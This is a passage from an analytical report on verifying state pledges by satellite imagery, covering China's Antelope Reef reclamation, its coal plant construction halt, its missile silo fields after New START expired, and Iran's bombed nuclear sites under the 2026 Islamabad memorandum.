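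The dredging had been going on for about three months before Damien Symon, who tracks such projects in satellite images, drew public attention to it in early January. Ship-tracking data would have been of little help. The Maritime Executive's *China is Dredging Out Another Island Outpost in the South China Sea* (2026) reports that 22 large dredgers were at the reef on 11 February, but that commercial services that track ships by their broadcast signals showed only a handful of fishing boats in the area.

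The same article cites an estimate by the Open Source Center, a research group, that reclamation covered about 3,700 acres, two and a half times the figure AMTI gave a month later. The most likely explanation is that the group counted all the reef surface that dredging had affected, while AMTI measured dry land. In August, after the dredgers had left, AMTI's figure was 1,458 acres, according to PortNews' *China completes 1,458-acre island reclamation with deep-water harbour in South China Sea*. The 2 per cent fall from March is probably due to differences in how analysts drew the shoreline. A halt that set a limit in acres would need an agreed definition of land and a margin of at least 2 per cent.

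Images of Antelope Reef from 25 September showed levelling, heaps of gravel and cranes compacting the ground for a runway. Ben Lewis, who runs the open-source platform PLATracker, expects the first landing by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026). He had not yet seen excavation for the ammunition and fuel stores that a large base would need. China has not acknowledged a military base there, and its state media have said the island will be used for weather forecasting and research. When Vietnam protested, China replied that the Paracels were its territory and that the work would improve living conditions, according to Cebu Daily News' *China turns Antelope Reef into massive regional power base*.

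Antelope Reef lies outside the area that Lu named in 2015, so the new island does not break his statement. China's halt on making land in the Spratlys seems broadly to have held, because AMTI treats Antelope as China's first major project anywhere in the South China Sea since 2017. Vietnam has been catching up in the Spratlys. It created 641 acres in the ten months to March 2025 (AMTI, *Scaling Up*, 2025) and another 534 acres over the following year (AMTI, *Keeping Score*, 2026).

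### Why Beijing ordered coal plants to stop

The coal halt began as the central government's attempt to undo the effects of its own reform, according to *Tsunami Warning* (Shearer, Yu and Nace 2018), a survey for CoalSwarm, a research group opposed to coal that later became Global Energy Monitor. Until September 2014 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, approved new coal plants. It then handed that power to the provinces, which also took over environmental approvals in March 2015. The provinces had been expected to match plants more closely to local demand, but approvals rose from an average of 5 gigawatts (GW) a month to 15. A typical Chinese coal unit has a capacity of 0.35 to 1 GW.

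By March 2016 the provinces had approved more than 245 GW of coal plants, although the average plant was already running less than half the time. In Shanxi, a coal-mining province, the local environmental bureau approved two plants that the national ministry had vetoed for their emissions, and then 21 similar ones in seven months.

Provincial officials expected the plants to stimulate their economies. Companies could borrow cheaply from state-owned banks, and regulated prices covered their costs plus a return. The system also shared running hours roughly equally among plants, so a new plant could count on selling some power even in an oversupplied province. Yuan Jiahai, a professor at North China Electric Power University, explains in Feng's *China is building coal power again* that an almost complete plant earns nothing while its loans still need repaying, so companies and local governments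 lobbied to change the restrictions.

Starting in March 2016, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a series of orders. The table gives Shearer and colleagues' count of the capacity each order covered, in gigawatts, and the status of that capacity in July 2018.

| Central order | Covered | Still in planning or permitting | Under construction | Frozen partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
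| March 2016: suspension of approvals and construction through 2017 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2016: no new permits or construction in "red light" provinces | 269 | 37 | 48 | 1 |
| September 2016: cancellation of listed projects | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2016: limits on plants that export power to other provinces | 24 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| January 2017: letters proposing postponement or cancellation | 98 | 7 | 12 | 31 |
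| September 2017: named projects to slow down until 2020 | 57 | 0 | 29 | 20 |
| September 2017: named projects to stop until permits were in order | 35 | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Total, without double counting | 512 | 44 | 107 | 57 |

The largest order rated provinces by their need for new plants and initially gave all but four a red light. But it exempted plants that heated homes, plants in poor districts and plants that sent power to other regions. These exemptions let 85 GW go ahead in red-light provinces, including the 48 GW under construction, so nearly half of the construction that the survey found under restriction was probably lawful.

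News reports described the plants listed in the January 2017 letters as cancelled, but the letters cancelled only 3 GW and proposed postponing the other 95 GW until after 2020. A postponed plant that resumed construction in 2021 would have complied with the letters.

### Comparing the lists with the images

CoalSwarm already kept a database of every known coal unit of 30 megawatts or more, with a footnoted public page for each plant. For the survey, its researchers worked out which plants each order covered, allowing for the exemptions. They then used permits, Chinese news reports and dated images from Planet Labs to judge what had happened at each. They classed a plant that had been told to slow or stop as under construction if it showed further progress after the order, and as on hold if it showed none.

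China's 2017 orders helped outside observers by naming individual projects, which gave them something close to a set of declared sites. Construction progress at power stations is also easy to see in satellite images. pv magazine's *China to add 259 GW of coal capacity, satellite imagery shows* (2018) describes a February 2017 image of the Huadian Nanxiong plant that shows a largely unfinished station, and a March 2018 image that shows completed cooling towers. Vapour over the cooling tower at another plant, Zhoukou Longda, suggested that it was already running.

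The clearest evidence of defiance concerns the 35 GW of coal projects that the government ordered to stop in September 2017. By July 2018, about 11 GW, nearly a third, had resumed construction or never paused. Images of the Shangluo plant from July and November 2017 show that work continued after the order. Shearer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have either broken the rules or received permission without any public notice, and the images could not establish which.

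Compliance with the order to slow down is harder to judge. The researchers concluded that about half of the 57 GW had slowed little, if at all, but measuring a slowdown requires knowing how fast the company had planned to build, which images don't show. The cause of inactivity can also be unclear. In May 2018 the province of Shandong said that 12 illegally built units belonging to the aluminium company Weiqiao should stop, and images showed no activity at their two sites. But the inactivity began in March, before the province announced its plan, so the images cannot establish that the plan caused it.

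### The disputed 259 gigawatts

CoalSwarm reported 259 GW of coal capacity "under development" in China, which is close to the size of the entire American coal fleet. Many people took this to mean that China was building 259 GW. The BBC's *China coal power building boom sparks climate warning* (McGrath) opened by saying that work had restarted at hundreds of power stations. According to IFRF's *CoalSwarm research suggests 259 GW of coal-fired capacity being built in China*, the International Energy Agency's Clean Coal Centre objected that the figure could be a gross overestimate, because a commercial database showed only 74 GW under construction.

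Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different categories of plants. The 259 GW included 76 GW on which building had not begun and 57 GW on hold. CoalSwarm counted 126 GW under active construction, of which the orders covered 107 GW. The comparable gap is therefore between 126 and 74 GW. That is still large, though a database that relied on official status might have left out plants that were officially suspended. If each station had two units, the 107 GW would amount to roughly 50 to 150 stations, and construction at some of those had never stopped, so "hundreds" of restarts was an exaggeration.

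CoalSwarm's narrower finding, that images showed 46.7 GW of new and restarted construction, is better supported. Feng reported it in August 2018, before the full survey appeared. The database behind the full survey listed 936 GW of operating coal plants in China at the end of 2017, about 5 per cent below the China Electricity Council's 981 GW, partly because the database leaves out small units. The comparison suggests that the database's coverage is good, but it does not test the judgements about which suspended plants were still under construction.

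Global Energy Monitor still updates the tracker twice a year and publishes sources for each plant, so readers can challenge individual entries. The 2018 rules counted a proposal as shelved after two years with no sign of activity and as cancelled after four. This keeps abandoned proposals from inflating the total, but it can also exclude a plant whose owner is waiting for a policy change.

### What became of the halt

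The central government had begun to relax the halt before the survey appeared. Electricity use rose 9.4 per cent in the first half of 2018, and several provinces ran short of power that summer. In May the National Energy Administration let four provinces restart construction and eased restrictions in four others. Some of the work that satellites recorded in July may therefore have been legal, although it would have broken the rules a few months earlier.

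According to the Sierra Club (2019), Global Energy Monitor and its partners reported in the spring of 2019 that developers had quietly restarted dozens of suspended coal projects. Caixin Global's *China’s Renewed Embrace of Coal Power Bucks Global Trend* (2019) reported that the China Electricity Council, which represents the power companies, had proposed raising the national ceiling on coal power capacity from 1,100 GW in 2020 to 1,300 GW in 2030. The NDRC's *关于做好 2019 年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019), a notice on cutting excess capacity, reported that China had closed more than 20 GW of outdated coal units since 2016 and met its target two years early. It also told local authorities to keep dealing with illegally built coal power. Because the target was for closing old units, the NDRC could meet it while construction of new ones continued.

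CoalSwarm had warned that the new plants would push China past its 1,100 GW ceiling, but the country met the deadline, ending 2020 with about 1,080 GW by the council's count. Yuan had predicted that it would stay under the ceiling. But Shearer and colleagues had also described how the government could do so without stopping construction. It decided each year which finished plants could connect to the grid, and in 2017 newly connected capacity fell to 38 GW, from an average of 61 GW in previous years. Satellite images suggested that companies had completed more plants that year and were waiting for permission to connect them. A country can therefore stay under a ceiling on operating capacity while it accumulates finished plants that are not yet operating.

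The orders did have some effect. None of the 13 GW cancelled in September 2016 was in development two years later, and only 2 GW of new proposals appeared in the first half of 2018. The orders were least effective against plants already under construction, whose owners had borrowed money and local governments wanted them finished.

### Who has to stop

On the reefs, the Chinese state controlled the dredgers, so a working dredger was good evidence of what the government was doing. A precisely worded pledge would have removed most of the doubt about whether the government had kept it. At a coal plant, a moving crane might mean that a company was ignoring Beijing, that a province was protecting the company, or that Beijing had quietly changed its mind. Satellite images look the same in all three cases. An observer needs permits and exemption lists to distinguish the cases, and China published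 only some of these documents.

This ambiguity would matter in an international agreement. A government that had promised a halt could blame a breach on its companies, perhaps truthfully. Other governments could not easily check this claim, but they could check whether the work stopped after they complained. An agreement could make each state responsible for all construction on its territory and set a deadline for stopping work after a complaint. Chinese data centres would need such a rule as much as coal plants do, since companies and local governments have a stake in building them too.

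## Missile silos after the end of New START

China began digging new missile silos in 2020 without announcing them. It has never accepted a limit on its nuclear arsenal, so building them broke no promise. Outside analysts found the silos in commercial satellite images in 2021, but five years later they still could not tell how many held missiles. In Russia, American inspectors used to check whether a silo held a missile by asking their hosts to open it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, gave them that right until it expired in February 2026. Two pairs of researchers have proposed ways for satellites to do part of the inspectors' work.

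### Domes in the desert

On 30 June 2021 the Washington Post reported that China was building more than 100 silos near Yumen, a city on the edge of its north-western desert. Decker Eveleth, a researcher linked to the Middlebury Institute, had found them in images from Planet Labs. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 sites across about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected groups of ten sites to what may be launch-control posts.

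The images had a resolution of only 3 m, but that was enough to find the sites because inflatable domes covered most of them. Analysts already knew such domes from Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where silo parts had been visible outside them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* (2021) estimates that a standard dome covers 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels at 3 m. A shaft 6 m wide, like one the federation's analysts had seen at Jilantai, would fill about three pixels, so the domes made the sites much easier to find even though they hid the shafts.

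The domes concealed the construction and also protected it from the weather. Winter temperatures around Jilantai fall below −25°C, which can crack fresh concrete, and sandstorms cross the desert sites. The domes are more than 16 times as large as the Minuteman shelters that Moscow complained about in the 1970s, but China had no agreement under which another government could object.

Lewis and Eveleth think the discovery would have been impossible without frequent images of wide areas. A typical high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so photographing the whole Yumen field would take about two dozen, and nobody had a reason to order pictures of an empty desert. They first said that construction began after February 2021, but corrected this when older images showed that it had started in March 2020, with most of the work coming after February 2021. The field had existed for about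 15 months before outsiders reported it, though it was small for most of that time. The federation counted only 11 shelters from the early phase, all rigid, garage-like structures rather than domes.

Once analysts knew the pattern, they quickly found more fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, published on 26 July 2021, described a field near Hami, 380 km north-west of Yumen, where work had begun less than five months earlier. Matt Korda, a researcher at the federation, had spotted it when only 14 domes were up and crews had cleared the ground for another 19 silos. The grid suggested that the field would eventually have about 110 silos. On 12 August a research institute of the US Air Force reported a third field near Hanggin Banner, in the Ordos area of Inner Mongolia. It had at least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes, according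 to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). American intelligence agencies probably knew about many of these sites already, though they had not said so publicly.

The covers only delayed identification. A commercial radar satellite image of one dome at Yumen in July 2021 showed the frame of the airlock, vague outlines inside and a lot of activity at the centre. Better evidence came by late 2021, when builders had removed more than 40 domes across Yumen and Jilantai, exposing what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with wide-turning roads for missile transporters. The federation still called the sites "suspected" silos because China had neither confirmed nor denied what they were. The federation also warned against confirmation bias. Its analysts had found other sites in China with similar spacing that sharper images showed to be wind turbines.

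### How many silos hold missiles

The three fields have room for up to 320 missiles, but images of their construction could not show how many China meant to install. In July 2021 the federation calculated how the roughly 230 silos at Yumen and Hami might affect China's warhead numbers. China's long-range land-based missiles could then carry about 185 warheads. If the new silos stayed empty, that total would not change. If every new silo received a missile with one warhead, it would rise to about 415, and with three warheads per missile it would pass 875, almost five times the existing total.

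Jeffrey Lewis, Eveleth's co-author, leaned strongly towards thinking that many silos would stay empty, while Eveleth took no position. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to destroy all 4,600 to be sure of hitting the missiles. The layout at Yumen looks much more like that plan than like China's older missile bases. China studied the American plan in the 1980s, but chose instead to dig shallow holes disguised as silos.

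The Pentagon gave the latest official American estimate in its annual report to Congress on China's military, dated 23 December 2025. It said China had "likely loaded more than 100" silos at the three fields with DF-31 class missiles, about a third of the total (quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). The previous year's edition said only that China had loaded "at least some". Outside estimates were much lower. In September 2025 Patton and Podvig cited independent experts who thought China had loaded about 30 of its new silos.

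Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that the federation's team regularly checks the three fields in commercial images but had not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's figure. He suggested that the figure might rest on human sources or intercepted communications. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, still listed the number of silos China will load as unknown.

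Korda's difficulty is hard to reconcile with an argument he had made two months earlier. Morić and Korda wrote in November 2025 that missile loading was increasingly easy to detect, because it takes about half a day and needs a crane, a transporter and a security escort. By a US government rule of thumb, images with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 m can show such equipment, and simulations suggested that commercial satellites pass often enough to catch it. A hundred loadings should therefore have left many traces in an archive of near-daily images. Either the Pentagon's figure is too high or crews can load missiles with less chance of being seen than the simulations imply. The second explanation would weaken any plan that relies on satellites to detect missile loading.

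A loaded silo may also not be ready to fire, and overhead images of its closed lid don't show whether the missile has a warhead or whether the lid works. In 2021 the federation thought that China normally kept warheads off its missiles in peacetime. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China has about 34 deployed warheads and keeps the rest in storage. If that estimate and the Pentagon's are both right, most of the missiles in the silos have no warheads on them. The Pentagon also reported that procurement corruption had left some silos with malfunctioning lids.

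### What ended with New START

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, with no further extension possible. It limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, which helps explain why the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that each country deployed more than 1,700 warheads, although both said they were within the limit.

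New START gave each side several sources of information besides its own satellites. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and warheads, and between exchanges they notified each other when a weapon moved base or changed status. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. At a silo, inspectors checked the coordinates and looked in from a distance after the crew opened the door. To count warheads, they chose a missile, and the hosts showed them its front section with a cover over the warheads. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the result with the declared number.

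These inspections checked only a sample of missiles. If, hypothetically, one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten random checks would find at least one such missile about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Morić and Korda say that inspections rarely uncovered direct violations, and that a refusal to cooperate or answer questions was a better sign of cheating.

New START's verification arrangement broke down before the treaty expired. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and access. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired, but no agreement has capped either arsenal since February 2026.

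In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, and that it saw no imbalance that endangered American security. The judgement shows that American analysts, who had the best satellites and good reason to be suspicious, trusted their coverage. They also had more than a decade of Russian declarations to compare new images with, a record that becomes less useful each year. Morić and Korda take the judgement as proof that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection, but a finding that Russia had not cheated on a large scale cannot show that such cheating would have been detected.

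The judgement is strongest for launchers, because a new silo field or an extra submarine takes years to build. It is weaker for warheads. If Russia added one warhead to each of 200 existing missiles, its silos would look the same. Morić and Korda expect that both countries could put hundreds of stored warheads back on their missiles, which would require no new construction.

### Opening the doors for satellites

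Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement without inspectors, under which each side would have to help the other's satellites monitor it. They call these steps cooperative technical means. The steps would oblige a state to put things where satellites can see them, whereas the 1972 rule only forbids each side to obstruct the other's satellites.

The two governments would begin by restoring what they had before 2023, reaffirming the New START limits, resuming the data exchanges and notifications, and promising again not to interfere with satellites. They would also set up a commission to handle disputes. The agreement could be a political commitment rather than a treaty, which would avoid ratification and make it easier for other nuclear states to join.

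The next steps would test the declarations. A limited number of times a year, the inspecting side could choose which silos to see and give the host a time window to open the doors. Commercial images at about 30 cm may not show whether an open silo holds a missile, but Morić and Korda think that satellites with a resolution of 10 cm could do so in good weather. The host could help by lighting the shaft, painting the missile's nose a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in each empty silo. It would also announce each loading in advance.

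The simpler way to count warheads is a counting rule, which assigns a fixed number to each type of missile so that nobody has to look inside. Alternatively, the host could take the cover off a missile chosen by the other side and leave the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, exposed while a satellite passes. The satellite could count the cones but could not tell a warhead from a decoy, so the count would be an upper limit on the number of warheads.

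Bombers and lorry-mounted missile launchers would carry codes painted large enough to read from orbit. Crews could remove the markings from a launcher before it left on patrol, to hide its position. Morić and Korda accept that this would never confirm the total number of mobile launchers, but New START did not either. Its inspectors had to give an hour's notice before a base locked down, which was often long enough for the Russians to drive launchers out.

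Remote checks would disturb a base less than visits do, so an agreement could allow more of them. In the invented example above, making 30 checks a year instead of ten would raise the chance of finding an overloaded missile from 65 to about 96 per cent if each remote check were as reliable as an inspector's. Remote checks would be less reliable, at least at first. A host could put an inflatable dummy in a silo to make it look loaded, or cover a missile to make the silo look empty. It could also describe a loading as maintenance, or time the work to fall between satellite passes.

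Morić and Korda concede all of this, and that their scheme would at first be less likely to catch violations than one with inspectors. They reply that small deceptions are hard to scale up, because a base that reported far more maintenance than its neighbours would attract attention even if no single operation looked wrong. This argument is reasonable for a build-up large enough to change the military balance, but not for a handful of extra weapons.

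If the proposed agreement relied on commercial images, either side could show evidence of a violation to the other and to the public, an advantage New START lacked. Governments have often been unwilling to publish such evidence because it would reveal how good their satellites are.

### Proving that a silo is empty

Patton and Podvig, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, consider how a government could show on its own that it was keeping a unilateral pledge if there were no arms control agreement. They call this demonstrative verification. Their main example is a state with 300 silos that pledges to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. They suggest that China could use the method to show that most of its new silos are empty.

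The state would publish the names and coordinates of all 300 silos. It would then compile a confidential list of 200 empty ones, attach a long random number to each entry, and run each entry through a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but anyone later given the text can run the same function and check that it produces the same code. By publishing the 200 codes, the state would commit itself to the list without revealing it.

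Every six months the state would open one silo, chosen by a random source it could not control. Patton and Podvig suggest a service at the University of Chile that publishes a new random number every minute, derived partly from earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport. In their example, the number published at 19:30 on 17 June 2025 selects entries 138 and 142. The state reveals the text of both entries, and outsiders check them against the published codes. Another part of the same number determines which of the two silos the state must open the next day.

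The state would then have to prove that the silo is empty. Satellites may not be able to see to the bottom, so Patton and Podvig propose leaving the lid open for a long period, since an open lid is much easier to detect than an empty shaft. Missiles and especially warheads need a controlled environment, so no state would be likely to leave one exposed to rain and dust. This method would suit silos built to withstand the exhaust of a missile that ignites its engine inside them. Alternatively, a crew could livestream the opening, filming without a break from a recognisable garrison gate to the silo. The crew would paint a pattern on the ground there, which satellites could photograph days later to confirm the location.

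Suppose the state secretly kept 150 missiles instead of 100. Only 150 silos would then be empty, so its list of 200 empty silos would include 50 that held missiles. If it left them loaded, each draw would have a one in four chance of selecting one for opening, and the chance of exposure over five years, or ten draws, would be about 94 per cent. With only ten extra missiles, it would be about 40 per cent. The state could instead unload the 50 extra missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig point out that this would take 100 operations every six months, which others would probably notice.

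The procedure is vulnerable to a list with repeated entries. The state could name 50 of its empty silos twice, using a different random number each time so that the codes would differ. Every silo it opened would then be empty. The procedure reveals two entries rather than one because a pair naming the same silo would expose the duplication. Patton and Podvig admit that the chance of such a match is "rather small". In this example it is about 0.25 per cent per draw, because only 50 of the 19,900 possible pairs match, or about 5 per cent over ten years. Revealing 20 entries each time would raise it to nearly 40 per cent per draw, but it would also tell other countries the location of up to 20 empty silos every six months, which a state that uses empty silos to confuse an attacker would not want.

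Choosing the silo a day ahead is also risky, because a determined crew might empty it overnight. Patton and Podvig say this timing guarantees that the state cannot remove a missile before the opening, but they estimate that removing the warhead section takes at least several hours and removing the missile takes several more. Drawing the silo a few hours before the opening would be safer. Continuous satellite coverage of the two named silos would also help, and it is feasible because observers would know where to look.

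These gaps make the proposal more useful for a state that wants to be believed than for deterring one that intends to cheat. It covers only silos, so it would exclude China's 100 or more mobile launchers, and it does not count warheads. Patton and Podvig say it complements treaties but cannot replace them. They have designed a field experiment to test whether satellites can confirm a demonstration, and would prefer to run it at one of the 50 empty silos the United States keeps.

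Both pairs of researchers also want to monitor warheads in storage, which New START barely covered. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons that no treaty has ever limited. A host country could lay metal chains or compacted sand across the roads to a bunker, or block its doors with concrete and radar reflectors. Radar change detection could then show whether anybody had disturbed the barrier. This would show that the weapons had stayed in place, but not how many there were.

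### Counting aircraft by algorithm

Commercial satellites already produce more images than people can review, so Morić and Korda rely on software for routine monitoring. Their example is Dyagilevo, a Russian air base in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow, which the German radar satellite TerraSAR-X imaged in 2020. An algorithm found the aircraft in the radar images, sorted aeroplanes from helicopters and counted them. It also compared passes to detect which objects had moved.

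In their proposed agreement, software of this kind would watch bomber bases in all weather. When the sky cleared, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes painted on the aircraft. This makes sense because radar is poor at telling similar aircraft apart. Some differences are too small for either kind of satellite to detect. The fins that distinguish nuclear-capable B-52 bombers from the others are about 30 cm long, the size of one pixel in the best ordinary commercial images.

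Even an algorithm that recognised each bomber correctly 95 per cent of the time would count all 20 bombers at a base correctly on only about 36 per cent of passes. Repeated passes would correct random mistakes but not one that recurred every time, such as a failure to recognise bombers parked under a particular kind of shelter.

Deliberate deception produces this kind of recurring error. The researcher Jingjie He warned in May 2026 that automated analysis can be deceived. An algorithm learns what a bomber looks like from examples, so a decoy that shares the features it relies on may pass as a bomber, and a real aircraft with an altered outline may go undetected. A human analyst might not be fooled by the same image, but an analyst who reviews only what the software flags would never see the aircraft it missed. People could check a random sample of the unflagged images. Optical and radar images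 of the same place would also be harder to fake together than either alone.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, in the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the largest nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated the statement, first endorsed by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

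The statement contained no limit on any arsenal and no steps towards one. It did not replace New START, restore the data exchanges or provide for any monitoring. An American official had said beforehand that no deal was expected, and Moscow had been arguing that a new agreement should also cover France and Britain. Still, a dialogue is more than there was before, since Washington and Beijing had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and China had declined to continue after American arms sales to Taiwan.

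Two remarks from that day suggest what a bargain might involve. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing". A cut of that size would remove more than half of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the US military stockpile. China had about 620 at the start of 2026. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China usually does, but left out its usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may mean little, because Trump's account suggests that Beijing still wants the cuts.

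Even if China agreed to stop digging silos, the halt would no longer achieve much, because the three silo fields already exist. It would have to cover the loading of missiles or the production of warheads. A halt on loading would need an agreed figure for how many silos were full on the day it began. The Pentagon estimates that more than 100 are loaded, but outside analysts have been unable to confirm this. China could settle the number by opening some of the silo lids.

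## Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Iran has twice agreed to freeze its nuclear programme while diplomats worked on a larger settlement. IAEA inspectors verified the first freeze, which began in January 2014, from inside the plants. When Iran agreed to the second, in June 2026, it was already keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, so outsiders had to judge from satellite images whether it was rebuilding.

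### The standstill of 2013 to 2015

Iran agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The plan took effect in January 2014 and applied during the negotiations that led to the full nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran promised to make no further advances at its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or at the reactor it was building at Arak, and to build no new enrichment sites. Footnotes defined "no further advances" for each site. At Natanz, for example, Iran could replace a broken centrifuge only with one of the same type, and at Arak it could not install the reactor's remaining components.

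Within days Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told parliament that construction at Arak would continue. The text and its footnotes allowed some construction, because they barred particular steps towards a working reactor but not all building on the site. A satellite would have photographed lorries and workers whether the work was allowed or barred, whereas an inspector could look for the missing components.

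The IAEA had daily access to Natanz and Fordow, visited the workshops that made centrifuges, and reported every month. In November 2014 it noted that Iran had begun feeding uranium gas into one newer centrifuge at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, suggested that this might break the agreement. The United States raised the issue with Iran, which agreed to stop. No satellite could have detected the activity, because it involved one machine among thousands in a closed building.

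### Strikes, lost access and new roofs

By June 2025 that deal had collapsed, and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of this material on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. Enriched further, it would be enough for about ten bombs at the planning figure of 25 kg each.

Israel hit the main above-ground enrichment building at Natanz on the first day and left it "functionally destroyed", in the words of the IAEA's Rafael Grossi. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 12 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, and other American weapons struck Natanz and collapsed tunnel entrances at Isfahan. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. On 12 June Iran had declared a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel's attack prevented the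 visit. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

For six months satellites showed little change at the damaged sites. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran* (2025), the analyst Spencer Faragasso said Iran had inspected the bomb craters at Fordow but there was very little sign of repair. In December 2025, Iranian crews built a roof over the wrecked building at Natanz, and in early January they finished a similar one at Isfahan. CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026) describes both roofs and quotes three analysts on their purpose.

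Three analysts thought Iran was using the roofs over its damaged buildings to hide something other than reconstruction. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, thought Iran wanted to find out whether assets such as highly enriched uranium had survived, without Israel or the United States seeing what it found. Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security also expected crews to be recovering material or rubble. Sean O'Connor of Janes, a defence intelligence company, judged that the roofs were more likely meant to obscure activity than to make a building usable again.

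The surrounding damage supports the analysts' view that crews were searching through rubble rather than starting to rebuild. The electrical system at Natanz still appeared destroyed, and a centrifuge hall cannot run without power. At Isfahan, the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) found that the building next to the one with the new roof was still in ruins, although someone had cleared a way through its middle. The evidence cannot rule out a later switch to construction, because the roofs would hide either activity. It also doesn't show what, if anything, the crews recovered. Iran has not explained the roofs.

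Many observers think Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In late January 2026, dirt filled two of the three tunnel entrances, and crews had cleared the third and built walls beside it. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that dirt covered all three by mid-February. Iran had also packed tunnels with dirt shortly before the June 2025 war, so the backfilling was probably a precaution against attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

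### What the June 2026 memorandum promised

The two governments agreed to end that war in the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which President Trump, President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran and the prime minister of Pakistan signed on 17 June 2026. News organisations have described Iran's nuclear promise in incompatible ways. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported that Iran had no right to restore its nuclear infrastructure. The Indian Express (2026) wrote that Tehran had reportedly agreed not to pursue military nuclear research. Ynetnews described a promise not to advance the nuclear programme during 60 days of talks.

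The written text contains none of these formulas. The earliest published version, in Axios' *READ* (2026), was a transcript of an American official reading the document aloud, and Axios warned that it might be inexact. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) is a better source because it reproduces a copy of the document. Its nuclear paragraphs match those in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) apart from punctuation and a few small words. The White House sent the text to Congress on 18 June, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026).

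Two of the memorandum's 14 paragraphs matter most here. In paragraph 8, Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". In paragraph 9, it undertakes to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until there is a final deal. The United States promised in return to impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The memorandum does not mention construction, repair or research, and it names no nuclear site.

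"Status quo" can mean a condition or a course of activity. If Iran promised to keep its programme in the condition it was in on 17 June, then repairing a bombed building would be a breach. If it promised only to carry on as before, it could continue work already under way at the same pace. Ynetnews reported that the Institute for Science and International Security took the clause to rule out new construction. That reading is sensible, since the promise was meant to stop Iran gaining ground during talks, but Iran could use the same words to defend the looser one. The 2013 agreement had avoided this argument with its footnotes.

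Under paragraph 12, the two countries will set up an "executive mechanism" to monitor the memorandum, but the paragraph doesn't specify its members, powers or starting date. The memorandum mentions IAEA supervision only for diluting the enriched uranium, under arrangements the parties had yet to agree on. It also has no equivalent of the 1972 ban on concealment measures, so Iran could put covers over its sites without breaking any specific term.

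### The repairs at Taleghan 2

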